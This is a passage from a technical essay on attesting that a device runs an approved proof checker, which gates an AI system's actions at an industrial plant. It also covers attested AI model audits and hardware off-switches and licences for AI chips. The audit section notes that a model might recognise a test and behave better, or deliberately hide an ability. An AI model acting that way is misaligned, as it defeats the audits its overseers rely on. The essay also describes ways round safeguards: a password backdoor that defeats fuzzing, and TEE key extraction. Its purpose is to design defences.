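If the plant's device attested once for each of its 200 daily permissions, attestation would take about a minute a day on hardware like the laptop and 41 minutes on a Raspberry Pi. Each attestation on the Pi would take about twelve seconds, which could be too long in an emergency. The device could avoid the delay by attesting at regular intervals instead, though the pipeline company would then rely on slightly older evidence.

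A hash tree also suits long lists, because a list of ten million entries needs only 24 hashes inside the proof. Chen and colleagues had left open how to make the work of proving grow more slowly than the list.

With anonymity, which the plant doesn't need, one healthy device could pose as many devices, a problem the 2008 protocol doesn't have. Hofmann and colleagues therefore add a linkage tag, a number derived from the challenge and a key unique to the device. A device's attestations for the same challenge all have the same tag, but its tags for different challenges look unrelated.

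This system relies on the manufacturer even more than a property certificate relies on its certifier. The expected responses depend on the software state, so the manufacturer would have to supply new responses for each new version of the checker.

These times cover only a few hashes, a signature check and similar steps. Russinovich and colleagues report that producing a zero-knowledge proof takes several orders of magnitude more work than the computation it covers. If proving a ten-minute build took 1,000 times as long as running it, the proof would take about a week. For this reason, Imamura uses signed TEE reports for builds and audits instead.

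### Hidden versions and later faults

Suppose the pipeline company accepts the list of three checkers, and six months later somebody finds a soundness bug in con-leche. Hiding which checker a device runs does little to slow the withdrawal of approval. The company removes con-leche from the list, and a device that still runs it fails the next attestation. That failure reveals which checker the device was running, as would a sudden pause for an update on the day the bug is announced.

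Past permissions are harder to deal with. If the pipeline company had recorded exact hashes, it could identify the permissions that con-leche issued. Because the versions were hidden, it knows only that one of three checkers approved each of about 36,000 actions. It can ask the plant to recheck all the proofs, but it has to rely on the plant to produce them.

The commitments offer a better solution if the pipeline company stores each signed commitment and the plant stores each r. After the bug is found, the plant can reveal x and r for a disputed permission. Because the commitment is binding, the plant cannot pretend to have run something else. It could also use the exclusion check from the 2006 protocol to show that an old commitment does not contain con-leche, without revealing what it does contain.

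A plant that had run the faulty version might claim to have lost r. Nobody could then recover the version from the commitment, however much computing power they had. The contract could treat a missing r as an admission, or require the plant to open each commitment to an independent auditor at the time of the attestation. The auditor would again be a trusted third party, but it would only have to keep records, not judge software.

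The pipeline company may also have little recourse against certifiers. Chen and colleagues note that, in common practice, certifiers are liable only for intentional misbehaviour, not for weaknesses they failed to detect. If a hidden but certified software version opens the valve wrongly, the company may be unable to show who made the mistake.

Zero-knowledge proofs also add another program that can have soundness bugs. Russinovich and colleagues include in the trusted computing base the tools that translate a property into equations and any equations written by hand. A mistake in either could let a device with an unlisted checker produce a valid proof. The verifier would see nothing unusual, because the proof hides the unfamiliar hash that an ordinary quote would reveal.

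The case for hiding the configuration looks weak for the shared valve. The pipeline company bears part of the harm if the checker fails, and secrecy protects little when the list contains only three publicly available programs. An attacker who can submit proofs doesn't need to know the version, because it can try every published exploit. The plant could instead send its exact hash over an encrypted connection, under a contract that forbids the pipeline company from sharing it. This would keep the hash from outsiders but would not stop the pipeline company from favouring one vendor. Hiding makes more sense for personal computers, where a bank or film distributor has more power than the customer and a mistaken approval does less damage.

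## Can a machine establish the property itself?

In every method so far, a vendor, a certifier or the operator's staff examine a particular checker and judge it sound, and the device then shows that it runs that checker. Researchers have proposed leaving the examination to software, which could monitor a running program, verify its accompanying proof, or audit its source code and sign the result. The relying party would still have to identify the examining software by its hash, but that software might change less often than the programs it examines.

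### Watching a program as it runs

In the semantic remote attestation that Haldar and colleagues proposed in 2004, a device runs its applications inside a trusted virtual machine. Here, "virtual machine" means a program that executes portable code, like the Java Virtual Machine, rather than a simulated computer of the kind SEV-SNP protects. Applications can act only through the virtual machine, so it can monitor every operation. The portable code also keeps information that ordinary machine code loses, such as the type of each piece of data.

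A relying party can have the virtual machine check that an application uses only a restricted interface for input and output, report the application's current state, or run an analysis program the relying party supplies. Before trusting any result, the relying party checks the signed hashes of the virtual machine and everything beneath it. These hashes must also cover the standard libraries, because an attacker could leave the virtual machine intact and replace its security manager with a weaker one.

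Haldar and colleagues built two prototypes by modifying a Java virtual machine. One ran a simplified version of Gnutella, a file-sharing network whose members accepted each other's messages without checking them. An attacker could announce that a victim's computer had every file anyone asked for, flooding it with requests. In the prototype, a server sends each member a small "protocol watcher", which the virtual machine runs. The watcher checks that the member announces only its own network address and offers only files that exist on its machine.

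With or without the watcher, sending 5,000 messages and receiving the replies took between 9.5 and 10.2 seconds, and 10,000 messages took between 18.5 and 20.8 seconds. Each exchange took about two milliseconds, nearly all of it network delay, so checks this simple made no measurable difference. An analysis that took a millisecond per message would have added about five seconds to the 5,000-message test.

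The other prototype was for a project in which volunteers' computers search for prime numbers of the form 2^n − 1. The server sends a test program that times a fast Fourier transform, the search's main calculation, and measures the accuracy of the machine's sines and cosines. The virtual machine runs the tests and signs the results, so the server can give each computer suitable work. The results show what the computer can do, but not that it will return honest answers.

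Neither prototype used trusted hardware, because the researchers had none, so an attacker in control of the operating system could have forged the evidence. In a blog post on the proposal by Haldar and colleagues, Bechtold objected that it was unclear whether a virtual machine could provide all the kinds of information relying parties need, and that the method worked only for Java and similar languages.

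In the plant, a trusted layer of this kind could stop the checker from opening network connections or reading an unapproved axiom file. It could not easily confirm that the checker accepts only valid proofs, because it would have to check every accepted proof itself.

Monitoring works better when the rule is much simpler than the program. *Logical Attestation* (Sirer, de Bruijn and colleagues, 2011) describes a monitor for the routers that direct internet traffic. Each router announces to its neighbours how many steps away each destination is, and it can attract traffic by announcing a route shorter than the real one. The monitor sits between a router and its neighbours and blocks any route shorter than the shortest one the router has received. It can apply this rule without anyone evaluating the many versions of router software.

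### What no program can decide

Software could instead analyse a checker before the device runs it. But no program can correctly decide, for every possible checker, whether it is sound. This follows from Rice's theorem, published in 1953, which applies to any property that concerns what a program computes and that some programs have and others lack. No program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

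To see why, suppose somebody had an analyser that always gave the right answer about soundness. For any program Q, a programmer could build a checker that handles a submitted proof as follows:

1. It tests the proof with a checker known to be sound, and accepts the proof if it is valid.
2. If the proof is invalid, it runs Q, and accepts the proof if Q ever finishes.

This checker is sound exactly when Q runs forever. The analyser could therefore tell, for every program Q, whether Q ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

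The theorem leaves several options open. An analyser can be reliable if it may also answer "don't know". The device would then refuse some good checkers but never run a bad one. Programmers can also use a restricted language in which the property is easy to check. Sirer and colleagues also point out that it may be impossible to determine beforehand whether a program will open a particular file, yet trivial to notice when it does.

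The theorem also doesn't rule out proving that one particular program is sound, as the proof for con-leche shows. Developers could find such a proof, and a device would only have to check it.

### Programs that carry proofs

George Necula developed this idea in the 1990s as proof-carrying code. It works like this:

1. The device's owner publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only its own memory.
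2. A developer writes a program and a proof that it obeys the policy, and sends both.
3. Software on the device works out, from the program's machine code, which statement the proof has to establish.
4. A small proof checker confirms that the proof establishes this statement.
5. The device runs the program and doesn't need to monitor it for violations of the policy.

Suppose a program adds up a list of n numbers, which it reads from positions 0 to n − 1. The policy requires 0 ≤ i < n whenever the program reads position i. A short proof shows that the program complies, since i starts at 0 and rises by one after each read, and the loop stops when i reaches n. If a programmer lets the loop run once more, the last read is at position n, so the policy requires n < n. This is false, so a sound checker accepts no proof of it.

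Nobody has to sign the program. If an attacker changes it, either the device rejects it because the proof no longer fits, or the changed program still obeys the policy. The device must still trust the software in step 3, which could produce the wrong statement. In 2001 Andrew Appel described a "foundational" version that removes this software from the trusted computing base by stating the theorem directly in terms of the processor's instructions.

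In the plant, a small attested checker, K, could verify each new release of the main checker before loading it. The policy would require the precise property described earlier, that the release accepts only valid proofs in logic L. The developers would send C3 with a proof that it has this property, and nobody would have to add C3's hash to a list.

K would never have loaded C1 or C2, because both accept some invalid proofs and the statement about them is therefore false. There would be no old approvals to withdraw, and an attacker who restored an earlier release would gain nothing, because any release that K accepts obeys the policy.

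All of this depends on K, since a soundness bug in K would let someone load a checker that accepts everything. An urgent repair might also have to wait while the developers update its proof. If K is fast enough and its logic suits the plant's safety rules, the device could use K to check the AI system's proofs, without C3.

K's axioms limit what it can establish. Ordinary reasoning about programs is enough to show that C3 follows the rules of L, but showing that those rules never lead to a contradiction takes assumptions beyond L. This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which applies if L is consistent and can express basic arithmetic. This is why con-leche's guarantee holds only if a certain set theory is consistent.

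Imamura notes two other limits. Whoever checks the proof needs a copy of the code, so the method doesn't suit a vendor who wants to keep the code secret. The proof can cover only properties its logic can express, such as memory safety.

### How far AI has reduced the cost

Proof-carrying code requires proofs that few developers have had the resources to write. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

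In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to change this. A language model's invalid proofs are harmless because the checker rejects them and the model tries again. Kleppmann thought it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a small, verified checker, though Lean's official kernel was neither very small nor verified.

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that they had used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing (feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see if it crashes).

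The researchers turned these fuzz tests, which try only some inputs, into theorems that cover every input below a size limit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that each of 239 test programs exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all.

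The proofs are very long. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives a total of about 180 million lines for the Rocq proof assistant, with about 600,000 lines for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Nobody will read proofs this long, but that isn't a problem as long as people read the theorems and Rocq's kernel works correctly.

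These theorems are about compiled code, which is what a device runs and what proof-carrying code needs. A similar theorem about the plant's checker would rule out the memory bug in the earlier example, where a malformed proof file altered the running program. The device would have to refuse files larger than the theorem covers, and its processor would have to match the one in the theorem. Anthropic's proofs assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux, so they don't cover the same library compiled for an Intel chip.

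Comparing this work with seL4 overstates the saving, because the seL4 proofs show that the kernel does what its specification requires, whereas most of the proofs in this work show only that a program doesn't crash. That isn't enough for a proof checker, which could accept invalid proofs without ever crashing. But OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression software follows its published format. That proof and con-leche's soundness proof, which Claude models also wrote, are closer to what a checker needs.

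### Recording who vouches for what

A controller may need several kinds of assurance at once. A laboratory might vouch for the checker's soundness, the operating system for which program is running, and an analysis tool for its isolation from the network. Sirer and colleagues built an operating system called Nexus that combines such statements. Each one is a label of the form "P says S", which records both the statement and who made it. In the plant, the labels might be:

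```
Laboratory says sound(C3)
Nexus says process12 speaksfor C3
Analyser says not hasPath(process12, Network)
```

The second label means that any statement from process 12 counts as coming from C3. Nexus can issue this label after hashing the file from which it started the process.

The owner of a valve, file or other resource sets a goal that the labels must imply. A program requesting access must supply a proof that they do, and a component called a guard checks it. No algorithm can always find such proofs in this logic, so Nexus leaves the search to the requesting program.

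The logic limits the damage from a bad source. If the laboratory contradicts itself, anyone can derive "Laboratory says S" for every statement S, but the contradiction does not let them derive "Analyser says S". An owner can also limit what they delegate, for example by trusting the laboratory only about soundness.

Some statements stop being true. A signed label with the statement "it is not yet 19 March" will be false on 19 March, though its signature will still be valid. For such facts, the guard in Nexus queries a designated program each time and gets a yes or no that nobody can reuse. Approvals can be withdrawn the same way. The laboratory signs "if C3's approval is still valid, C3 is sound", and the guard checks with a designated program whether the approval is still valid.

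Sirer and colleagues distinguish three reasons for trusting a program. Someone may have approved it by name or hash, an analysis may have shown what it can do, or another program may have altered or confined it so that it cannot do harm. Their demonstration, a small social network called Fauxbook, uses all three.

Fauxbook's developers write code that handles users' messages but cannot read them. The users trust Nexus and the web framework by hash. An analysis tool confirms that the developers' code is legal Python and imports only permitted libraries. Python also lets a program reach forbidden functions indirectly, so another tool rewrites any code that could do this. The messages are in containers that the developers' code can store, cut and join but not inspect, so Fauxbook could not count votes, which would require reading the messages.

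Nexus also addresses the film distributor's problem from the early papers on property-based attestation. The viewer's computer sends the distributor a label stating that an analyser found no way for the player to write to the disk or the network. The distributor must trust Nexus and the analyser, but doesn't need to know which player the viewer is using. The viewer could still record the film by pointing a camera at the screen.

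The guard could check proofs of fewer than 15 steps in under a millisecond, and all the proofs the researchers wrote for their applications were that short. Checking permissions slowed the Fauxbook web server by at most 6%. However, verifying a label that carried a cryptographic signature took about a thousand times as long as accepting one made on the same machine.

The labels would make an investigation easier for the plant, because each permission would come with a record of whose statements justified it. But those statements could still be false. If the laboratory missed a bug in C3, the guard would accept a valid proof based on the laboratory's mistaken statement.

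### A hardware signature in place of a proof

A relying party might want software to examine a program whose code it is not allowed to see. This is possible if the examination takes place in a TEE. Russinovich and colleagues call the result a confidential computing proof. The two sides agree on a public program that tests whether some private data has a property. The program runs in the TEE, reads the data, and requests a signed attestation report only if the test succeeds. The recipient then checks that:

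- genuine hardware signed the report;
- the measurement in the report belongs to the agreed program, and this program tests the property correctly;
- the report covers the right question, such as the right hash or date.

The signed measurements were taken before the program received the private data, so the report reveals only that the test succeeded. The report does the same job as a zero-knowledge proof, but its reliability comes from the hardware instead of mathematics. If a cosmic ray flips a bit and the error goes undetected, the TEE might sign a false result, while a zero-knowledge proof with the same error would fail verification.

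In return, the program runs at nearly full speed. Russinovich and colleagues put the overhead of recent TEEs below 10%, far less than that of producing a zero-knowledge proof. Either kind of evidence is quick to verify:

| Evidence | Size | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed SGX report | about 2,355 bytes | 27 milliseconds |
| Compressed SEV-SNP report | about 640 bytes | 13 milliseconds |
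| Simple zero-knowledge proof | as little as 64 bytes | under 1 millisecond |
| Nova, a zero-knowledge system, for a large computation | about 9 kilobytes | about 100 milliseconds |

### Linking an audit to the running program

A signed audit of source code is useful only if the device runs a program built from that code. Imamura's attestable audit proposal of October 2026 makes this link with two certificates. An attestable build produces the first, which ties the source code to the finished program. An audit program in a TEE produces the second, which ties the same source code to a verdict.

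If C3 were proprietary, the plant's verifier would receive something like this, with shortened hashes:

```
Device's quote
  program          f706...8a9c

Build certificate
  program          f706...8a9c
  source code      51be...c420
  build settings   0d72...96fb

Audit certificate
  source code      51be...c420
  build settings   0d72...96fb
  private files    e93a...17d8
  audit settings   (readable)
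  verdict          (readable)
```

The verifier checks the hardware's signature on each certificate and confirms that approved versions of the build and audit programs produced the certificates. It then checks that the program hash in the quote matches the one in the build certificate, and that both certificates contain the same hashes for the source code and build settings. If all these checks pass, the device is running a program built from the code that the audit examined.

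The build settings matter because the same source code can produce different programs, for instance if a compiler option turns off a safety check. Comparing all these values stops a developer from pairing a good audit of one program with the build certificate of another.

The build and audit programs have to be public so that the verifier can compute their measurements independently, but C3's code can stay secret. The device doesn't need a TEE. In one of Imamura's examples, an ordinary Linux machine with a TPM reports the hash of a script, and the audit certificate for that script comes from a TEE elsewhere.

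Proof-carrying code also fits this scheme. The developers could give the audit program a soundness proof for C3 as a private file, and a proof checker inside the TEE could verify it. The operator would learn that the proof is valid without seeing the proof or the code. But the theorem must be understandable without the code, or its definitions could hide a loophole.

Imamura's prototype for Python scripts does much less. It runs in an SGX enclave on a rented Microsoft machine. It checks a script's syntax, then uses a scanner called Bandit to look for risky patterns such as hard-coded passwords. The enclave records the verdicts with the script's hash, and the signed report contains a hash of this record.

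This shows that existing audit tools can run in a TEE with little adaptation. Imamura did not implement the step in which a verifier compares an audit certificate with a build certificate and a running device. The signed record leaves out the build settings, audit settings and private files. The prototype did no fuzzing and checked no formal proofs.

Such certificates need no nonce, because they describe a finished calculation, and the developers can reuse them for any number of devices. If a firmware revocation forces the developers to repeat both steps and the build is not reproducible, the new program may have a different hash, and the plant would then have to install it.

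An operator who has C3's source code doesn't need any of this, because its staff can run the audit on their own machine.

### Attested tests of AI models

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to safety tests of AI models, whose developers often keep the weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) secret. The auditor wants to keep the test questions secret too, because the developer could use them to train the model to pass. Both send their material encrypted to a TEE, which runs the test and publishes a signed statement in a public log. The statement contains the score and the hashes of the model and the test.

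Later, a user can send a question to a TEE that loads the model and checks its hash against the log. The TEE returns the answer with a signed statement linking it to the model, the question and the score. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such records in court to show that the model in control at the time of an accident had passed its audit.

They tested the design with Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which cannot use graphics processors. To fit the model into memory, they had to compress it by storing each weight less precisely. They used 500 prompts for each of three tests. The table gives results for general knowledge and toxic responses:

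| Setup | Correct answers | Toxic responses | Words or word parts per second | Cost per 100,000 words or word parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed model in an enclave | 51.4% | 2.4% | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Compressed model, same number of processor cores, no enclave | 52.6% | 2.0% | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Uncompressed model on a graphics processor | 58.9% | 2.6% | 202 | $0.12 |

Running the language model in the enclave made little difference to the scores but cost 48 times as much as running it on the graphics processor. Most of the extra cost comes from using an ordinary processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to about five times with graphics processors that support TEEs.

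The compression is a bigger problem for the audit. Schnabl and colleagues let a developer compress a model inside a TEE, test the small version and then offer users the full one, with a certificate showing that the small version is a compressed copy of it. The certificate doesn't show that the two models behave alike, and in this test their accuracy differed by more than seven percentage points.

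A signed score also cannot show that the test measures what matters. A model might recognise the test and behave better than usual, or deliberately hide an ability, and running the test in a TEE doesn't help with either problem.

### What a clean verdict means

Imamura's framework accepts any automated audit and attaches no fixed meaning to its verdict. The relying party has to decide what each kind is worth:

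| Audit | What a clean result shows |
|---|---|
| Pattern scanner | The tool found none of the risky patterns it looks for |
| Fuzzing | The program didn't fail on any input that the fuzzer tried |
| Review by an AI system | That AI system, with those instructions, reported no fault |
| Formal proof | The program has the stated property, if the assumptions hold |

A clean fuzzing run can still provide evidence about ordinary use. If a program passes three million tests drawn at random from normal inputs, one can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in a million such inputs. But the plant's AI system can choose its inputs, and it needs only one that makes the program fail.

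A malicious developer can also defeat fuzzing, for example by writing a checker that accepts any file containing a secret 16-byte password and storing only the password's hash in the code. A fuzzer that tried a billion passwords a second would need about 10^22 years to try them all. Requiring a proof of soundness would exclude this checker, because it is unsound and so no valid proof exists.

The OSS-Fuzz libraries show how large the difference can be for non-malicious software. Google's project had already fuzzed them, but the attempt to prove them safe uncovered bugs that, according to Anthropic, had gone undetected for years. OpenNET reports hundreds of such bugs, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parser.

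Even with prescribed audit settings, which Imamura recommends, a developer can repeat an audit that involves chance and show only the favourable results. Fuzzing and AI reviews usually involve chance. Suppose an audit detects a certain flaw 90% of the time. A developer who runs it 22 times with identical settings has about a 90% chance of getting at least one result that misses the flaw. The audit program could prevent this by entering the source code's hash in a public log before each run, so that everyone can count the attempts. A formal proof doesn't need this precaution, because earlier failed attempts don't make a valid proof less reliable.

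No audit covers a property that nobody thought to specify. A proof that the checker accepts only valid proofs doesn't show that it will finish within an hour, or that it keeps the plant's data private. Haldar and colleagues found that most existing analyses protected a computer from the programs it ran, whereas a relying party wants to know whether a program follows the rules of some larger task. They hoped to develop a language in which relying parties could state such requests, but somebody would still have to know which properties to ask for.

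### Forged verdicts

Signed verdicts give an attacker more machines to target. To fake an ordinary quote, the attacker has to forge evidence from the plant's own device, but with attestable audits, an attacker could produce a false audit certificate using a signing key from any processor that the verifier accepts. Every plant that relied on the certificate would then run the bad checker.

The TEE.fail attack, which extracts such keys with cheap equipment, requires physical access to the machine. Imamura therefore recommends that builds and audits run in the data centre of a neutral cloud company, so that neither the developer nor the customer can reach the hardware. Russinovich and colleagues suggest accepting only processors known to be in a trusted data centre. Both measures require trusting the hosting company as well.

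Schnabl and colleagues propose running the same audit on TEEs from several manufacturers. A relying party that demands matching results from all of them is safe unless an attacker breaks every one. But each TEE holds a copy of the secret code or weights, so an attacker can steal these by breaking any one TEE. A public checker with a public proof avoids this trade-off, because there is no secret to steal and anyone can recheck the proof on their own computer.

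## Which method suits a device that must run an approved proof checker?

Anyone can recheck a public proof, but doing so takes a program, and the plant's operator has to know which program that is. This leads to a general argument that every form of attestation must rely on an exact hash or a trusted name.

### The regress argument

The argument has five steps:

1. If a device claims that its software has a property, something has to establish that the claim is true.
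2. Whatever establishes it is a program, or a person who relies on programs.
3. The relying party has to know which program or person it was, because an attacker could supply a false one.
4. If the relying party identifies that program by a property, it has made another property claim, which leads back to step 1.
5. The chain cannot go on forever or form a loop, so it ends with a program identified by its exact hash or with a party trusted by name, usually through its public key.

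Step 2 applies even to proof-carrying code, whose proofs Imamura describes as self-certifying because a valid proof is valid whoever sends it. A program still has to check the proof. A mathematician could check a short one by hand, but not one with 600,000 lines.

If the relying party runs the checking program on its own computer, it needs no attestation, so step 3 is weaker. The relying party still has to obtain the right program, for example by compiling source code that its staff have read.

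As for step 5, two programs could each check the other, but an attacker who replaced both could make the replacements report that the checks passed. Rowe excludes such loops from his formal model of measurement. Every chain of measurements in the model starts at a root of trust, and no component can measure itself, even indirectly, so nothing in the system can measure the root.

The argument therefore seems sound, and Imamura accepts its conclusion for attestable audits. The build and audit programs have to be open to inspection, or the relying party has to trust whoever supplies their hashes.

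Despite this argument, property-based attestation may still offer a benefit. The program at the bottom can be smaller than the programs it checks, change less often and receive more scrutiny. An ordinary allowlist also relies on named parties, including the chip's manufacturer and whoever evaluated the software. In practice, the important questions are how large the bottom part is, how often it changes and who approves the changes.

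### Five methods and five events

The plant could use any of these methods:

- **Exact hash:** the operator keeps an allowlist.
- **Signer with a version floor:** the verifier accepts any release that the developers have signed, if its security version is high enough.
- **Property certificate:** an outside laboratory certifies each configuration.
- **Hidden configuration:** the device proves that its configuration is on a list without revealing which entry it is. The plant and the pipeline company both have to sign each entry.
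- **On-device check:** a small checker, K, which the operator approves by hash, loads any release that comes with a valid proof of soundness.

Each method has to cope with five events, and each event involves some bad software that the verifier should refuse:

- **Feature release:** the developers publish a harmless update, and an attacker makes a tampered copy.
- **Soundness repair:** the developers publish C3, so C1 and C2 become unacceptable.
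- **Stolen key:** a thief obtains a key that signs approvals and uses it to approve a bad checker. The key belongs to the operator for exact hashes and for K, to the developers for the signer rule, to the laboratory for certificates, and to one of the two companies for the hidden list.
- **Changed compiler:** the developers rebuild the same source code with a new compiler, which may have introduced a soundness bug.
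- **Dishonest vendor:** a vendor submits a checker with a deliberate weakness.

Each cell in the table gives, in order, what happens to honest devices, whether the verifier refuses the bad software, and who has to act. "Wait" means a device with the new software fails attestation until somebody approves that software.

| Method | Feature release | Soundness repair | Stolen key | Changed compiler | Dishonest vendor |
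|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | Wait; yes; operator | Wait; yes, after deleting the old hashes; operator | Work; not until the operator replaces the key; operator | Wait; only if staff notice the bug; operator | Work; only if staff notice the weakness; operator |
| Signer with a version floor | Work; yes; nobody | Work; yes, after the floor rises; developers and operator | Wait for newly signed copies; not until the operator rejects the key; developers and operator | Work; no; nobody | Work; no; operator, if it finds out |
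| Property certificate | Wait; yes; laboratory | Wait; yes, after revocation; laboratory | Wait for new certificates; not until the operator rejects the key; laboratory and operator | Wait; only if the laboratory notices; laboratory | Work; only if the laboratory notices; laboratory |
| Hidden configuration | Wait; yes; both companies | Wait; yes, after either company withdraws the entries; both companies | Work; yes, because the thief has only one of two keys; the company that lost its key | Wait; only if an evaluator notices; both companies | Work; only if an evaluator notices; both companies |
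| On-device check | Wait for a proof; yes; developers | Work; yes, because K never accepted C1 or C2; developers, before release | Work; not if the thief replaces K; operator | Wait for a proof; yes, if the proof covers the machine code; developers | Work; yes; nobody |

The signer rule causes the fewest delays because only the developers have to approve a release. For the same reason, it is the only method that lets a dishonest vendor's checker through without anyone else making a mistake.

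Waiting often causes less downtime than the table suggests. After a feature release or a change of compiler, the plant can keep using the version it has already approved. Only a soundness repair forces it to stop. Even if the plant had stopped for two days for each of four Lean kernel repairs in the summer of 2026, it would have lost only eight days. A second approved checker without the same bugs could have prevented much of that downtime.

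The on-device check protects best against bad software, but it needs a soundness proof for every release. It also relies on K being sound and on the theorem covering every weakness that matters.

For one plant with competent staff, exact hashes seem the best choice for the checker and everything beneath it. The staff can still require a property certificate or a formal proof before adding a hash, so the plant benefits from that evidence while the verifier only has to look up a value. A group of plants without their own experts would do better with a shared laboratory, as long as each operator can also block a hash immediately.

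A signer rule better suits software that cannot influence the decision, such as a program that displays the device's status. The operating system must isolate this program from the checker, and the operator should approve that operating system by hash.

### A small checker with proofs above it

A device can combine the methods by approving a small base by hash and using proofs for the software that changes more often:

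| Layer | Contents | Basis for acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The security chip | The manufacturer's certificate |
| Pinned base | Startup software, a small operating-system kernel, K, its axioms, and the theorem that every main checker must satisfy | Exact hashes |
| Main checker | The current release, with its libraries and settings | A soundness proof that K accepts, or a certificate until such a proof exists |
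| Requests | The AI system's proposed actions and proofs | The main checker |

When the device starts, it measures the base before running it. K then checks the soundness proof for the main checker, and the device records the main checker's hash and starts the checker. The verifier compares the base's hashes with its allowlist but doesn't need an approved hash for the main checker. The recorded hash still lets the operator block a particular release or investigate it later.

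The base must contain the theorem as well as K. If an attacker could change the theorem from "accepts only valid proofs" to "finishes within an hour", K would correctly accept a proof about a useless checker. The software that turns the plant's safety rules into statements and the software that signs permissions must also either be in the base or have their own proofs.

Existing tools don't quite fit this design. The soundness proof for con-leche, the verified checker for Lean's logic, is a Lean proof, so K would have to be a Lean checker too. If K were trustworthy enough to check that proof, the plant could use K to check the AI system's proofs directly. Con-leche's theorem also doesn't cover the compiled program. Candle's theorem does, but it is for a different logic.

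So for now, the plant would have to either rely on a certificate to accept a Lean-based main checker or use K alone. A separate main checker is worthwhile if it is much faster than K, needs frequent new features or can handle proofs that K cannot.

### When C3 changes the pinned checker

Now suppose the soundness bug was in K. C3 therefore includes a repaired version, K2, with a new hash.

Someone outside the device has to approve K2. If the device automatically installed any replacement whose soundness proof the old K accepted, an attacker could use the bug in the old K to make it accept a false soundness proof for a malicious replacement.

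The repair could proceed as follows:

1. The operator withdraws the old K's hash, and the controller stops accepting permissions from the device.
2. The staff evaluate K2 and approve its hash.
3. The device installs K2, restarts and receives a new signing key.
4. K2 rechecks the main checker's soundness proof before the device runs the main checker.
5. The main checker rechecks the library of proved facts and the proofs behind earlier permissions.

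If the main checker's soundness proof does not rely on the bug, K2 will accept the proof and the main checker can stay the same. If K2 rejects the proof, the device cannot issue permissions until the developers supply a valid proof or a different main checker.

During this repair, the plant has all the usual problems of an exact list, including the delay before a withdrawal reaches the controller. The layered design helps only if such repairs are rare. Suppose K needs one repair in two years, the firmware and operating system together need three updates a year, and the main checker has 11 releases a year. The operator must then approve seven changes to the base in two years, compared with 29 approvals if every release of the main checker also needed one.

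Lean's official kernel would have been a poor choice for K in the summer of 2026 because its developers repaired it so often. A simpler checker might need fewer repairs, but one that nobody has attacked may only appear stable.

The plant's operator can approve K2 without anyone else's agreement. Approval is harder when the device constrains several rivals, because each may fear that another will use an update against it.

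### How proposals for AI chips handle updates

The same problem arises with the guarantee processor that Petrie and colleagues propose for enforcing rules on AI chips. Depending on the configuration, anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could set the rules.

In Dalrymple's original version of the idea, the rules would also limit future rules. For example, they could forbid any update that made chips report to an authority. This resembles the layered design, since it needs a formal language for rules and a bottom layer of firmware that nobody can update. Petrie and colleagues think this is probably infeasible for early versions. The bottom layer would have to be correct from the start, and the language would have to be flexible but simple enough to analyse.

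The technical report in the same series relies on signatures instead. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give a procedure in which the processor:

1. hashes the proposed firmware;
2. checks each signature on that hash against a list of authorised signers;
3. counts each signer only once;
4. installs the firmware if at least k of the n authorised parties have signed it.

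An update can change k or the list of signers, so anyone who can meet the threshold once can change who approves every later update.

Owners might refuse an update that restricts them. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring a periodic licence that names a minimum firmware version. The processor stops the chip if the licence expires or the firmware is too old. If a licence lasts three months, the owner can ignore a soundness repair for up to three months. A shorter licence speeds up repairs but requires delivering licences more often, including to chips with no internet connection.

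They also consider a permanent fallback version that would allow limited use of the chip without a current licence. It would protect owners from losing all access, but nobody could patch a security hole in the fallback without the owner's cooperation.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a simpler mechanism that fixes more of the design at the factory. Thousands of small circuits in each chip block essential operations unless they have recently received a signed licence. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100.

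The public keys for checking licences are part of the chip's circuit, so no accident or software attack can replace them, but the chip's makers also cannot replace them in existing chips if the signing key is stolen. Petrie therefore suggests that several parties jointly control the signing key and that different batches of chips use different keys. The proposal does not cover how these parties would decide whether to authorise a chip.

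*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes firmware that limits chips to approved functions and protects against restoring an older version. Alternatively, a verifier could approve and sign each workload separately. This gives closer control, but the verifier may need substantial access to the owner's algorithms.

### Joint approval by rivals

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examine the case where the signers are rival states. In their basic scheme, every approver must sign an update, and each update expires after a period such as three months. If the approvers cannot agree on the next version, a majority can postpone the expiry of the current one.

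Unanimous approval prevents a group of states from imposing rules that harm another. It also lets the approver most willing to accept risk limit how strict the rules can be. The extension prevents one state from disabling everyone's chips by refusing to sign, which would be especially dangerous if that state had secretly found a way around its own restrictions.

This scheme has a serious weakness when the update is a soundness repair. Suppose five companies share the hydrogen pipeline and use the scheme to approve K. One of them refuses to sign K2, perhaps because it is exploiting the bug. The other four then cannot install the repair. They can only extend K, which leaves the bug in place, or let K expire, which stops every device.

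Requiring fewer signatures would help. The table assumes that each company independently has a 10% chance of failing to sign within two days, and that a thief has a 1% chance of stealing each company's key:

| Signatures required | Refusals that block an update | Chance of approval within two days | Chance that the thief can approve an update |
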